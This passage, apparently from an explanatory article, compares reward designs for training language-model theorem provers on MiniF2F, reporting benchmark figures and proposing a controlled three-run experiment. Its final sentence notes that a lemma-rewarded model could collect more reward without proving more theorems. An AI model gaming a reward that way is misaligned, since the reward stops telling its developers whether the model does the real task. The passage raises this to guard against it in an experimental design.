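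Checking subgoals separately also finds sound work after a mistake, work that Kim and Yun's first-error rule ignores. HybridProver uses this information to finish proofs, not to calculate rewards. Working separately, its two models proved 49.6% of MiniF2F's test problems. Letting the second model repair sketches made from the first model's failed proofs raised this to 71.3%, and adding Sledgehammer raised it to 73.8%. Part of the gain comes from the extra computation, but the gain still shows that failed proofs often contain enough sound structure to be worth repairing. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so the experiments provide no evidence for or against the reward values.

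### Comparing the rewards directly

The papers on these systems don't compare a binary reward with a reward for proved lemmas on the same model and data. Kim and Yun's comparison is the closest, but they scored tactics rather than lemmas. Leanabell-Prover-V2's test counted closed goals, and ProD-RL's comparison changed several things at once.

Benchmark rankings can't settle whether rewarding proved lemmas helps. Within 32 attempts per problem on MiniF2F, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proves 75.6% of the test problems, and the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 proves 84.6%. Both used subgoals as training problems and based rewards on complete proofs, so the nine-point difference must come from something else, such as the base model, the data or other training details. That difference is also more than six times the largest gain that Kim and Yun got from adding tactic scores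 to an outcome reward. A nine-point lead for a prover with lemma rewards would therefore be little evidence, by itself, that those rewards helped.

A test could compare three training runs that start from the same model and use the same theorems and the same amount of computation. The first would use only the original theorems and a binary reward. The second would add lemmas proposed during proof attempts as separate problems, and the third would also reward the attempts that proposed them. Comparing the second run with the first would show how much practice on lemmas helps, and comparing the third with the second would show whether rewarding their proposal helps further. Each run should be judged by how many held-out theorems the trained model proves completely, since the third could easily receive more reward without proving more theorems.
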